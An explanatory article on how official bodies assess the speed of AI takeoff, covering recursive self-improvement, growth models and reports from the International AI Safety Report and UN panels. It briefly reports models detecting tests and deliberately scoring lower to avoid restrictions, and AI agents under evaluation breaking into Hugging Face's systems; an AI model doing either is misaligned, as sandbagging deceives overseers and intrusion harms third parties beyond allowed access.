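# How governments and international scientific bodies assess the speed of AI takeoff

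## What takeoff speed means and who assesses it officially

Takeoff speed is how quickly artificial intelligence (AI) would go from roughly human-level ability at most cognitive work to far beyond it. A slow takeoff would last years or decades, and a fast one months or less. Takeoff speed is separate from when AI reaches human level, since a takeoff starting on any given date could be slow or fast.

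Takeoff speed matters to governments because their procedures take time. A legislature that needs three years to pass a law on a new capability could manage it during a slow takeoff, but during a fast one the capability would be several generations out of date before the law passed. Since 2023, ministries, parliaments, intelligence agencies and intergovernmental bodies have published assessments of how frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) might develop. Much of the argument depends on whether AI systems will take over AI research and so speed up the development of their successors.

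### The main terms

AI R&D automation is the use of AI systems to do the research and engineering that produces new AI systems. A company whose models write training code and run experiments has automated part of this work. Some writers use the term more broadly. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a January 2026 report from a policy research centre at Georgetown University, counts any use of AI that accelerates AI research, which would include a coding assistant that saves an engineer ten minutes.

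The choice of measure matters a good deal. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, cite two figures from the AI company Anthropic. AI systems wrote over 80% of its approved code by May 2026, but in August they completed only 26% of its R&D work with nothing more than high-level human supervision. (The paper's authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic.)

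Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a loop in which AI systems build better AI systems. The strict sense of the term requires them to do this without people, while the looser sense also covers loops that include people, much as machinists have long used lathes to cut the parts for more precise lathes.

Officials use "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) in both senses, sometimes on the same day. On 30 November 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its *Technical primer*, which uses the term for full automation with no human intervention. The same day, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, cited an AISI finding that RSI had sped up sharply in recent months, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *UK PM Andy Burnham warns AI could advance faster than humans can* (2026), a second-hand summary of a Reuters report. If the summary is right, Burnham must have meant the looser sense, because a process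 that still needs people is not RSI in the strict sense. The line is no clearer outside government. Jackson's *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, written for the non-profit Institute for Security and Technology, addresses the problem of distinguishing routine AI development from "true" RSI.

An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop strong enough to compress years of AI progress into months or less. It would resemble a savings account whose interest rate rises with the balance, so that each doubling arrives sooner than the last. RSI in the looser sense need not lead to one. As Chan and colleagues point out, better computer chips have powered better chip-design tools for decades, and people still do enough of the work to limit the loop's speed. Popular writing often treats the terms as interchangeable. For example, the preface to Naam's sceptical essay *Where's the "intelligence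 explosion"?* (2026) describes a widespread belief that AI improving itself will bring a "fast takeoff" or "FOOM".

A bottleneck is an input, such as computing power, data, experiment time or human judgement, that limits progress no matter how fast everything else moves. For example, a bakery with a new mixing machine can still bake only as much bread as its one oven allows.

Finally, a time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. At that rate, a system with a two-hour horizon fails half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours, though it may finish them in five minutes. The non-profit evaluator METR tracks this measure. According to Chan and colleagues' summary of the trend, horizons at first doubled about every seven months and have doubled about every three months since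 2024. If the recent trend continues, horizons will reach tasks that take an expert several months by mid-2028. This extrapolation concerns the difficulty of tasks and does not show how much faster a laboratory would complete its research.

### Why partial automation may bring only a modest speed-up

Suppose a research project takes 100 working days, and AI takes over 80 of them at ten times the human pace. Those 80 days shrink to 8, the other 20 stay as they were, and the project takes 28 days. It has gone about 3.6 times as fast, well short of ten. In general:

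speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Here f is the share of the work, measured by time, that AI takes over, and s is how many times faster AI does it. Computer engineers call this formula Amdahl's law and use it to work out how much a program gains from extra processors. When f is 0.8, the speed-up cannot exceed 5, however large s is, because the 20 human days remain. The limit rises to 10 when f is 0.9 and to 100 when f is 0.99. Going from 90% to 99% automation therefore raises the limit tenfold, as does going from zero to 90%.

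Linch (2026), in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, lists computing power, data and research work as inputs to AI progress, and notes that AI assistance directly speeds up only the last. Doubling the speed of research work would therefore not double the speed of progress, just as physicists at Los Alamos who thought twice as fast would not have had an atomic bomb in half the time. Linch concludes that if overall progress has doubled in speed, research work must have sped up by much more. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reads a METR investigation as showing that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in pace.

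The formula implies that to double the speed of a chain of tasks, AI has to take over at least half of it, even if AI works instantly. Anthropic's 26% would allow a speed-up of at most 1.35 if people did everything else unaided. But AI also helps with much of the supervised work, so f cannot simply be set to 26%.

The formula treats research as a fixed sequence of tasks, but staff whom AI frees from coding can move to the remaining tasks, which raises the speed-up, while time spent checking AI's output lowers it. The formula also holds f constant, though the main concern is that f is rising. Chan and colleagues describe a 2026 model by Davidson and co-authors in which growth still becomes explosive when some tasks stay hard to automate, provided that automation spreads fast enough through both software and hardware research. That result shows what could happen in principle. Nobody yet has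 good data on which tasks will be hard to automate or how much they would slow the rest.

### Why full automation could differ

When f reaches 1, AI does all the research, so the ceiling disappears and the speed-up equals s. The workforce is then software and grows whenever that software improves, whereas a company cannot double its human researchers overnight.

Chan and colleagues estimate how large an AI research workforce could be. OpenAI's computers can generate on the order of 10 trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day, and a model uses about 500,000 tokens on a task that would take a human researcher one working day. That makes the computers' daily capacity equivalent to 20 million researchers, compared with the thousands that frontier companies now employ. The estimate could be about ten times too high or too low, and it assumes that expert-level systems would cost about as much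 to run as today's.

Would such a workforce accelerate progress without end, or would it run into ever harder problems? A simple model with fixed computing power shows what the answer depends on. Let r be the number of doublings of software quality that researchers gain from each doubling of cumulative research effort. Software quality here means, roughly, how much AI work a given stock of chips can do. Because ideas get harder to find, each doubling of quality takes 2^(1/r) times as much new effort as the one before. But after each doubling the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so effort piles up twice as fast. Dividing the first quantity by the second, each doubling takes

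2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^((1 − r)/r)

times as long as the one before. If r is 1.2, the factor is about 0.89. A first doubling of 4.5 months, which is the recent pace for training efficiency that Chan and colleagues use, would give way to one of 4.0 months, then 3.6, and so on. If r is 0.7, the factor is about 1.35 and the same series runs 4.5, 6.1, 8.2: research never stops, but it slows and keeps slowing. At exactly 1, progress holds a steady pace.

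Whether r is above or below 1 therefore matters a great deal, but the evidence for its value is thin. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) give central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI research, all on the explosive side of 1. The 90% ranges are wide, and for two of the three subfields they extend below 1, in one case down to 0.38. Ho and Whitfill also say that the empirical work so far has relied on flawed data and models.

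Chan and colleagues average these estimates and use them in a slightly more general model, where researchers working at the same time have a separate effect on output. In that model, each doubling takes 76% as long as the last, and progress is ten times faster than today after eight or nine doublings, or about a year and a half. With r at 1.2, the simpler formula above takes some 20 doublings, or about three years, to reach the same speed. Twenty doublings would be a millionfold improvement in software, and it is not known whether software can improve that much. Physical and computational limits must eventually push r below 1.

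The model also leaves out several things that could change the answer, most importantly computing power. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) treat AI research as the output of thinking and of computing power for experiments, and ask how far more of one can make up for a shortage of the other. If extra thinking cannot make up for a shortage of computing power, millions of AI researchers would spend most of their time waiting for the same chips. Chan and colleagues conclude from the limited data available that a software-only explosion is impossible if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but researchers have not established whether they must.

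The model also leaves out training data and the time that training takes. Large training runs can take three months or more, which is hard to reconcile with software doubling in quality every few weeks, although companies can also improve an existing model without retraining it from scratch. The historical estimates of r come from years in which computing power grew very quickly, so they may attribute to research some gains that came from bigger machines. If so, r would be lower with a fixed stock of chips. Most estimates also ignore improvements that developers make after the main training run, which could make them too low. Economists have tested this family of models against growth of a few per cent a year, far slower than the growth at issue here. When r is above 1, the equations produce infinite progress in a finite time, so they cannot hold indefinitely.

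At a workshop that CSET held in July 2025, experts reached no consensus on whether AI progress was more likely to accelerate or to plateau. More data may not settle the disagreement, because the two sides start from different assumptions about how AI research works.

### Kinds of official assessment

An official assessment is a document on the current state or future of AI that a government, legislature or intergovernmental body wrote, commissioned or mandated, whether or not it states official policy. The work of Chan and colleagues doesn't meet this definition, even if ministers read it. Official assessments fall into seven kinds, based on the method used to reach their claims.

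| Kind | Who writes it | Main evidence | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literature synthesis | Independent experts with a mandate from governments | Published research | Not binding; speaks for its authors |
| Scenario exercise | Government analysts or staff of intergovernmental bodies | Workshops, expert judgement, existing studies | Not binding; usually not a forecast or policy |
| Direct testing | State testing institutes | Their own tests of AI models | Not binding; a technical finding |
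| Intelligence judgement | Intelligence agencies | Secret and open sources, analysts' judgement | Not binding; speaks for the agencies |
| Legislative inquiry | Committees and commissions of a legislature | Testimony and written submissions | Recommends; speaks for the committee or commission |
| State risk framework | Ministries, regulators and standards bodies | Expert drafting and consultation | Usually guidance; can shape binding rules |
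| Negotiated declaration | Diplomats and ministers | Existing reports, then bargaining over the text | Speaks for the signatories; politically but not legally binding |

Almost none of these documents has legal force of its own, and they differ widely in whose views they represent. A negotiated declaration commits the governments that sign it, but any delegation can refuse to accept a sentence it dislikes, so the absence of fast takeoff from the text is weak evidence of what the signatories think. A literature synthesis can include claims that some governments would reject, since it doesn't need their agreement, but it depends on published research, and companies hold much of the relevant data internally. Intelligence agencies may know more than they can publish. Some grade their confidence on a verbal probability scale, which assigns fixed percentage ranges to words such as "likely", but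 outsiders cannot check the reasoning behind the grade.

A scenario is a coherent account of a possible future that planners use to test their plans. It usually has no probability attached, so publishing a scenario with a fast takeoff does not mean that a government predicts one.

AISI, which carries out direct testing, is a research organisation within the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* describes the institute's main public report as a shared evidence base that will inform policy decisions, while the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says the report is not meant to make policy recommendations. AISI's directors also wrote to the prime minister in de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI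 Security Institute*, which AISI published on the day of Burnham's remark about recursive self-improvement.

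## The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report synthesizes research on general-purpose AI, meaning systems such as chatbots and coding agents that can do many kinds of task. World leaders asked for it at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023, and an interim report, two full reports and two shorter "key updates" have followed. The report's most direct statement about takeoff, published in February 2026, is that progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically.

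### Who writes it and who has the last word

Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner and computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs the International AI Safety Report. The UK government commissioned the report and AISI houses its secretariat, according to a press release from the chair's office. The project's count of over 100 experts includes advisers and government nominees, while the writing team has over 30 members.

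*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes two rounds of review. Outside specialists comment on early drafts. A combined draft then goes to senior advisers, companies, civil society groups, and an Expert Advisory Panel nominated by governments and international organisations. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind reviewed the 2026 edition. The panel gives only technical feedback. The writers adopt comments where they think it appropriate, and no government or company has a veto.

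The 2026 panel has nominees from 29 countries, including China, and from the EU, the UN and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The United States has no nominee, though most frontier models are developed there. Researchers at American universities take part as writers and advisers, but as individuals.

The 2026 edition gives the writing team joint and full discretion over the content under the leadership of Bengio, the chair, who has "ultimate responsibility" for it. Presumably Bengio decides when the writers cannot agree. The edition also carries a disclaimer that the text does not necessarily represent the views of the chair, any contributor or the governments that support it.

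The International AI Safety Report formally follows its rule against making specific policy recommendations, but a minister could fairly read some passages as recommendations. For example, after describing how uncertain the future pace of AI is, it calls contingency planning across several scenarios "essential" and says regulators will need to consider frameworks that can adapt to sudden changes in the rate of progress.

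### The editions of 2024 and 2025

The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* came out in May 2024, six months after the Bletchley summit. In the foreword, Bengio wrote that advanced AI was developing very rapidly and that there was considerable uncertainty about how it would affect life and work. He said experts agreed on some matters but disagreed about AI's capabilities and risks, especially future ones. This disagreement has appeared in every full edition since.

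The first full edition followed in January 2025. Bengio (2025), in *International AI Safety Report*, lists an advisory panel nominated by 30 governments, the UN, the EU and the OECD. The edition covered more topics than its successor, including bias, environmental effects, privacy and copyright. It outlined trajectories of rapid progress and anticipated further growth in the computing power used for training. A year later the writers judged that events had largely matched both. However, one year is a short test, and spending on data centres is easier to predict than the capabilities of the systems trained in them.

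By October 2025, an annual report was no longer enough to keep policymakers up to date. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, by Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, introduced the first key update to provide current evidence between editions. In the update's foreword, Bengio wrote that significant changes can happen within months, sometimes weeks.

*International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2025) attributes much of that year's progress to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. Developers train them partly by rewarding correct solutions. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, the best models solved almost none at the start of 2024, about 40% late that year, and over 60% by mid-2025. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from over 100 fields, scores rose from under 5% for models of early 2024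 to about 26% in August 2025.

These gains came from a new training technique and did not require much larger models, which suggests that progress can get around a bottleneck in one place. But reasoning models also use more computing power every time they answer, so the technique moved some of the demand for chips from training to use.

According to the same update, the time horizon at a 50% success rate rose from 18 minutes to over two hours within a year. That is at least a 6.7-fold increase, or about 2.7 doublings, which means one doubling every four and a half months or less. The long-run average that the team uses elsewhere is seven months. A single year is weak evidence of a trend, but growth in the update's figures was already faster than that average.

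The October update to the International AI Safety Report was cautious about AI R&D automation. It described AI systems as complementing human researchers, not replacing them, and cited an evaluation of an autonomous research system whose papers had shallow literature reviews, many failed experiments and occasional invented results. Evidence on whether AI speeds up programmers was mixed. In large workplace experiments, developers with AI code completion finished 26% more tasks. In a controlled study of 16 experienced developers who knew their code well, AI tools made the work take 19% longer. The update suggested that differences in experience, project complexity and tools explain the gap. Both results come from tools that newer models have since replaced.

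The second key update, from November 2025, is also part of *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) and covers safeguards and risk management, so it bears on takeoff only indirectly. The number of AI companies with risk management frameworks more than doubled in 2025, according to a press release from the International AI Safety Report, but nobody knew how well the frameworks worked in practice. If progress accelerated, these frameworks would be among the first things to come under strain.

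### Three paths to 2030

The executive summary and conclusion of the 2026 International AI Safety Report both state, in slightly different words, that AI progress could slow, continue or accelerate. These three paths condense four OECD scenarios, with a stall and a slowdown combined into the first. The report states that there is "little expert consensus" on which path is most likely, and the evidence it cites for each differs considerably in kind and strength.

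#### Continuing at the current rate

Trends in the main inputs to AI progress support this path. The International AI Safety Report lists three inputs: computing power, data and better algorithms. For the most demanding models, training compute has grown about fivefold a year and datasets about 2.5-fold. Better algorithms have cut the computing power needed for the same performance by a factor of two to six each year. That range comes from a 2024 study that could not estimate the rate more precisely.

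The International AI Safety Report measures the trend in outputs by time horizon, the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, here at an 80% success rate. The time horizon rose from a few seconds in 2019 to about half an hour by late 2025, doubling every seven months. If that continued, AI would complete software projects lasting several hours by 2027 and several days by 2030. The report cautions that an 80% success rate is too low for many professional uses, and that the test tasks leave out much of what makes real work hard, such as incomplete information and coordination with others.

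"Current rate" also needs a definition. The edition puts the 50% horizon in 2025 at 2.5 hours. A year later, it would be about eight hours if it doubled every seven months, or 40 hours, a full working week, if it doubled every three months, the rate Chan and colleagues report for the period since 2024. Two people who both expect progress to continue at the "current rate" could therefore differ by a factor of five in their estimates for the end of the following year.

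Some of the projections for inputs are also hard to reconcile. The edition projects in one place that training compute will grow 125-fold by 2030, and in another that it will grow roughly 3,000-fold if the recent trend holds. Fivefold annual growth gives 125 after three years and 3,125 after five, so the two figures seem to assume different starting dates or different growth rates. A third figure, 10,000-fold, uses GPT-4, the leading language model of 2023, as its baseline. The estimates for algorithms are similarly inconsistent. The report states that progress at the upper bound would let developers reach the same capabilities with 10 to 100 times less compute by 2030, but a sixfold gain each year exceeds 1,000-fold within four years. These inconsistencies do not affect the argument that inputs are growing fast, but anyone planning around a particular number would need to check where it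 comes from.

#### Slowing or stopping

AI progress could slow because of a shortage of data, energy, chips or money. The technical supplement to the 2026 edition examines each of these, and its findings on energy and chips are fairly reassuring for developers, at least until 2030.

Data looks like the tightest constraint on scaling. The public internet holds roughly 10 trillion tokens of high-quality text, and developers already train on datasets approaching that size. Images and video could supply far more data, but a video frame carries less meaning than a paragraph, so developers would need new techniques to train models on them efficiently. Developers can also have models generate training data. This works well in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer, but errors may build up from one generation of models to the next in creative writing or strategic planning,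 where it can't.

The largest training runs of 2030 would need 4 to 16 gigawatts of power, enough for millions of American homes. According to the supplement, planned construction in the US would be enough for runs of about 10 gigawatts. Chip production could support models with 100,000 times the training compute of GPT-4 by 2030, ten times what the current growth rate would require.

The growth of frontier AI training also depends on funding. Frontier training runs cost about $500 million in computing resources at the time of writing, and the International AI Safety Report projected that the next generation would cost between $1 billion and $10 billion. Investors may stop paying for this growth if revenue disappoints. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 even though it had improved about as much as its size predicted, which suggests that a technical gain does not always repay its cost. The report calls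 uncertainty over investment a major reason why capabilities in the coming years are uncertain.

Progress could also slow because researchers run out of effective techniques before companies run out of money. Most evidence for the benefits of reasoning models came from mathematics and programming, and experts disagreed about whether the gains would carry over to fields where answers cannot be checked automatically. This is probably the better argument for a slowdown, since it would apply however many data centres companies build. But it rests on what researchers had not yet shown, and evidence from 2025 cannot settle whether the gains will have carried over by 2030.

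#### Accelerating dramatically

The third path depends on AI speeding up AI research. Bengio and colleagues write that if each advance that accelerates research also makes the next advance easier, "decades of progress could happen in years." They also cover whether this feedback loop exists, but little was known about that in early 2026.

Developers already used AI routinely to write training code, design hardware and generate training data. On a 2024 benchmark of AI research engineering, AI agents did better than human experts on two-hour tasks and worse on eight-hour ones. Neither fact shows how much faster a laboratory's research goes. Real research has ambiguous goals, and experiments to test whether a change to an algorithm improved the model can take a long time. Whitfill and Wu modelled such experiments as a bottleneck, and the edition lists slow feedback from large experiments among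 the factors that could limit acceleration.

The only probabilities the edition gives for acceleration come from a pilot study by METR. METR asked forecasters how likely it was that, within the next few years, AI would advance as much in two years as it did from 2018 to 2024. Forecasters who specialise in AI gave a median of 20%. "Superforecasters", who have forecast well on many kinds of questions, gave 8%. Estimates rose to 18% for scenarios in which AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects.

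The conditional estimate is the most informative. Even when forecasters assumed that AI could do research, they put the chance of a threefold speed-up below one in five. If they thought AI's inability to do research was the main obstacle, they should have found the speed-up quite likely, so they must have expected something else to hold progress back, perhaps computing power or experiment time. Or they may not have thought the condition through, which happens easily in a small pilot.

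The question is about six years of progress in two, a threefold speed-up. That is well short of an intelligence explosion, for which the edition gives no probability. If Cotra is right that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in pace, one company is already a good part of the way to the speed-up that most of the forecasters thought unlikely.

#### Does the edition favour any path?

The International AI Safety Report does not formally favour any of the scenarios it lists, but it leans towards continued improvement of some kind. It expects sustained investment to drive progress through 2030 and reports that most experts expect AI to keep improving. Its supplement finds that physical bottlenecks will probably not constrain progress before then. A complete stall therefore has less support in the text than its place in the list suggests. The report expresses no preference between continuing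 and accelerating progress, and it describes the empirical understanding of AI's feedback loops as "minimal".

Even the fastest scenario behind the 2026 statement ends in 2030 with AI at about the level of a capable human remote worker, or somewhat above it, which is roughly where a takeoff would begin. The three paths therefore mostly describe how quickly AI reaches that level. The discussion of what follows is a few sentences long, and its only claim is that the trajectory beyond 2030 is even harder to forecast.

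### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues organise much of the 2026 edition around what they call the evidence dilemma. AI's capabilities change quickly, while evidence about its risks takes time to collect and assess. A government that acts on weak evidence may entrench an ineffective or harmful policy, but if it waits for strong evidence, AI may cause harm before it acts.

Rules based on training compute show how early action can go wrong. Some governments impose duties on developers whose models exceed a certain amount of computing power in training. This seemed a sensible proxy for capability when bigger training runs were the main way to improve models. With reasoning models, developers could also improve performance by using more computing power on each answer, so a model below the threshold could do what regulators had expected only from models above it.

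In 2025, companies faced the other half of the dilemma and acted before the evidence was conclusive. Anthropic could not determine whether its Claude Opus 4 model had crossed the company's threshold for dangerous knowledge of weapons, so it released the model with stronger protections. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also added safeguards to new models as a precaution, according to the October update by Bengio and colleagues. A company can act on incomplete evidence more easily than a legislature because it can reverse its decision quickly.

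The faster AI improves, the worse the dilemma becomes. If a study takes 14 months from design to publication and time horizons double every seven months, the systems in use when it appears can handle tasks four times as long as the systems it examined could. If time horizons double every three and a half months, the tasks are 16 times as long, and even a good study describes technology that hardly anyone still uses.

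The conclusive evidence of a takeoff would be the acceleration itself, which might leave governments little time to act. With fraud or cyberattacks, a government that waits will see a growing number of cases and can estimate the damage. For a takeoff, it would have to rely on weaker signs. The International AI Safety Report suggests watching how AI performs on real tasks, how fast algorithms improve and whether qualitatively new capabilities appear. Governments will find it hard to follow improvements in algorithms, since companies often have stronger models in-house than on the market.

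One option is to decide in advance how to respond if a certain sign appears. Many of the companies' safety frameworks do this by requiring a given safeguard if tests find a given capability. Such a plan requires little action until then. But it depends on tests detecting the capability in time, and the 2026 edition presents considerable evidence that they may not. Some models can detect when they are being tested, and in experiments some have deliberately scored lower when told that a high score would restrict their use.

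The dilemma can also be overstated. Early and late mistakes are equally bad only if they are equally hard to undo, and repealing a requirement to report incidents or disclose test results would be much easier than reversing a takeoff. Such requirements also produce the evidence whose absence causes the dilemma. But regulations tend to stay once an industry has built itself around them, which is presumably why the report mentions entrenchment. The dilemma seems most serious for expensive and restrictive measures, and fairly mild for transparency requirements.

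### What a synthesis can show about something that has never happened

A literature synthesis works best when many researchers have studied the same thing. If 40 trials have tested a drug, a review can combine their results to estimate its effect. Nobody has observed an intelligence explosion, so a review has no observations to combine and cannot produce a base rate by covering more papers.

A synthesis can still examine the premises, such as whether training runs will have enough electricity, whether AI agents outperform engineers on two-hour tasks, and whether algorithms are improving. These are empirical questions, and the 2026 edition answers several of them reasonably well. A synthesis can also show that a claim that sounds like settled science rests on very little evidence. The 2026 edition cites more than 1,400 works, but its discussion of automated AI research relies on about half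 a dozen, including Owen's interviews with AI researchers for the research group Epoch AI, a theoretical analysis by Eth and Davidson, and METR's pilot study.

The International AI Safety Report cannot establish whether progress would accelerate if AI took over most research tasks. That depends on quantities that remain very uncertain in the economic models, and a synthesis of existing research cannot remove that uncertainty. Collecting forecasts helps a little, but forecasters read the same few papers, so their agreement would be weaker evidence than it seems.

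Publication adds a delay. The 2026 edition, published in February, uses evidence published before December 2025, some of which was already a year old by then. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' web page *International AI safety report 2026* repeats the three paths and concludes that risk management needs to improve. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) still cited the February edition in November. Readers who rely on the report at that date are learning about AI as it was before the year's largest changes.

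### Criticisms of its balance

*AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a response to the January 2025 edition, calls that edition's account of the field's problems comprehensive but objects that it focuses mainly on technical ways to reduce risk. The paper distinguishes safety from reliability, though the two are related, because a system may always do exactly what its designers intended and still cause harm through how an organisation uses it. The objection also applies to takeoff, since managers under commercial pressure decide whether to let AI run a laboratory's research with little supervision, and no test of the model will reveal what they will decide.

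The 2026 edition partly answers critics who wanted a broader view of AI in society. It has long sections on market failures, on competition between companies and countries, and on how societies can withstand shocks. But it also narrows its scope to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, leaving bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects to others, such as the UN's new scientific panel.

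Another possible complaint is that Bengio, the chair, has strong public views. In Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*, an interview for the February 2026 launch, he spoke of concerns that had been "only theoretical until this year". By September, in *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, he was calling uncontrolled frontier AI an unprecedented threat. Someone who doubts such warnings might suspect that a synthesis he is responsible for would lean the same way.

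Contributors to this edition hold differing views on how quickly AI could advance and be adopted. The writing group includes Tom Davidson, who has argued that automated research could cause a software intelligence explosion, and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote *AI as Normal Technology* with Arvind Narayanan. The edition cites that work for the view that organisations take years to adapt to new technology however fast it improves. Narayanan and the economist Daron Acemoglu are senior advisers. The text reads like a compromise among the contributors and is much milder than the chair's speeches.

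The report's mild assessments can also mislead. The February 2026 edition judged that current AI systems posed no immediate risk of loss of control, which would require sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully and an environment that gives the opportunity. That summer, AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) included Bengio's statement that all three conditions had come together in a real system. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but the February judgement had needed revision within eight months, in the direction that the more worried contributors would have expected.

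## United Nations assessments

Two United Nations expert groups have assessed how fast AI is developing. An advisory body reported to the Secretary-General in 2024, and a standing scientific panel published its first report in July 2026. Both concluded that AI was developing faster than governments could respond. Neither estimated how fast a takeoff would be, and the scientific panel included only a few sentences on AI that speeds up AI research.

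### The 2024 advisory body

The UN Secretary-General formed the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence in October 2023 to recommend how countries should govern AI together. Its 38 members came from governments, companies, universities and civil society. In its interim report that December, the body wrote that AI capabilities were emerging at a "rapid, unprecedented pace" (UN Secretary-General's AI Advisory Body, 2023).

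The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI published its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, in September 2024. Its members more or less assumed that AI development was accelerating and cited this as a reason for international action. They thought it highly probable that technical breakthroughs would transform current AI models, so they wanted a small UN office that could adapt as the technology changed. They did not know whether the hopeful or the dark predictions about AI were more likely to be right, and they chose to concentrate on near-term opportunities and risks.

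The 2024 UN report *Governing AI for Humanity* came closest to discussing takeoff when it considered an international AI agency with powers to monitor, verify and enforce. It did not recommend creating one at the time, but warned that AI's speed, autonomy and opacity could make it too late to respond once a threat had emerged. It also listed developments that might justify a stronger institution, including the prospect of uncontrollable AI systems, systems that nobody could trace to a person, company or state, and signs of "superintelligence". The report did not define superintelligence, but said it was absent from the AI of 2024.

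All of these triggers concern what AI systems are like rather than how quickly they are improving. If AI progress doubled in speed over a year, that would not itself be a trigger, although governments would have less time to react to the triggers on the list. The advisory body suggested that a future scientific panel could commission research on when to act.

### What the advisory body's experts expected

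The office of the UN's technology envoy surveyed 348 AI experts from 68 countries for the advisory body between 13 and 25 May 2024. It asked them whether the pace of technical change in AI would speed up or slow down over the next 18 months, compared with the previous three months. Of the respondents, 74% expected it to accelerate, including 30% who expected it to do so substantially, while 21% expected no change and 5% a slowdown. On a parallel question about the adoption of AI, 89% expected acceleration and nobody expected a slowdown.

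These answers are weak evidence about takeoff. The survey gave the development and release of new models as its example of technical change, so someone who expected a busier year of product launches could give the same answer as someone who expected an intelligence explosion. The survey also did not quantify "substantially", and three months is a short and noisy baseline.

The sample came from the networks of the envoy's office and the advisory body, with extra invitations to people in regions that such discussions often leave out. About three-quarters of respondents reported expertise in the politics, law or ethics of AI, and just over a third in training or developing it. The developers were slightly less likely than the others to expect technical acceleration (71% versus 76%), but the gap is too small to suggest that the overall result came from respondents unfamiliar with the technology.

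The forecast period ended in November 2025, and the majority seems to have been right. The UN's scientific panel later used a chart from the research group Epoch AI that tracks an index of about 40 benchmarks. The index rose by 8.1 points per year before April 2024 and by 15.3 points per year afterward. But the acceleration began a month before the survey, so respondents may already have included part of it in their baseline.

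### The scientific panel and its mandate

The advisory body's first recommendation was an independent scientific panel, and the General Assembly created one in 2025 through resolution 79/325. The Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members in February 2026 for three-year terms. They come from all five of the UN's regional groups and include two Americans and two Chinese, but they serve as individuals and may not take instructions from governments. Yoshua Bengio, who also chairs the International AI Safety Report, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines, lead the panel.

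The panel's task is to assess existing research and record scientific consensus and disagreement, without prescribing policy. The resolution bars it from covering military AI, which excludes one plausible cause of rapid acceleration. A state that feared losing a military lead might press ahead with automated AI research regardless of the risks.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) first met in March 2026 and published its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July, after about three months of work. The report expresses a broad consensus, but no member has to endorse every point.

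### How fast the panel thinks AI is improving

The panel's description of the pace of AI progress varies somewhat between sections of its report. The executive summary describes "rapid, and in some areas accelerating, progress". The introduction omits "in some areas" and refers to measurements that "show accelerating AI capabilities", while the chapter on AI science describes progress that "has not slowed down and is potentially accelerating". An explainer from UN News (2026) used the strongest wording, saying that capabilities are accelerating. The executive summary's wording fits the evidence best, because the measurements cover only benchmarks and software tasks.

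The executive summary also cites a study that found that the length of certain software tasks leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. If that continues, the panel writes, AI agents will soon complete tasks that take human programmers days or weeks.

The panel's chart suggests that the range of four to seven months for the doubling time combines an older rate with a newer one, rather than showing a margin of error. The chart gives a doubling time of 6.6 months for the earlier trend and 4.6 months for the period since October 2024. Someone who reads only the summary would miss that the faster rate is the more recent one. Chan and colleagues report a doubling time of three months, which is below the range.

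The meaning of "soon" depends on which doubling time is used. Going from a task of one working day to a task of two working weeks is a tenfold increase, or about 3.3 doublings. That would take 13 months at the fast end of the panel's range and 23 months at the slow end. In either case, the claim assumes that progress continues at the same rate and does not forecast acceleration.

The panel's main warning is that AI capabilities are improving faster than scientists can measure them and governments can adapt, as Bengio said at the launch (UN News, 2026). This could be true even if AI progress were slowing down, as long as institutions were slower still. The panel can therefore argue for better testing and oversight without settling whether a takeoff is likely, which may be one reason it barely tries to.

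### AI research, self-improvement and superintelligence

The panel discusses AI's role in AI research in a list of nine points about agents, meaning AI systems that plan and act with little supervision. It cites the research engineering benchmark that the International AI Safety Report also uses. It also cites MLE-Bench, a test built from real data science competitions, on which frontier systems have steadily improved. Because models have advanced since both sets of results, the panel treats the scores as a minimum for what current models can do.

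The panel comes closest to discussing takeoff in its comments on AI-generated code. AI developers reportedly use AI to generate 75% of their new code, and the panel writes that this creates a feedback loop that some forecasters expect to accelerate progress. It adds that faster progress would make loss of control more likely, because systems that might eventually outsmart people are harder to control.

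The panel gives little evidence for this point. The 75% figure comes from a single post by Google's chief executive, although the panel attributes it to "AI developers" in general. Anthropic's figure of over 80% suggests that Google was not unusual. The panel does not name the forecasters or cite a study of how strong the loop is.

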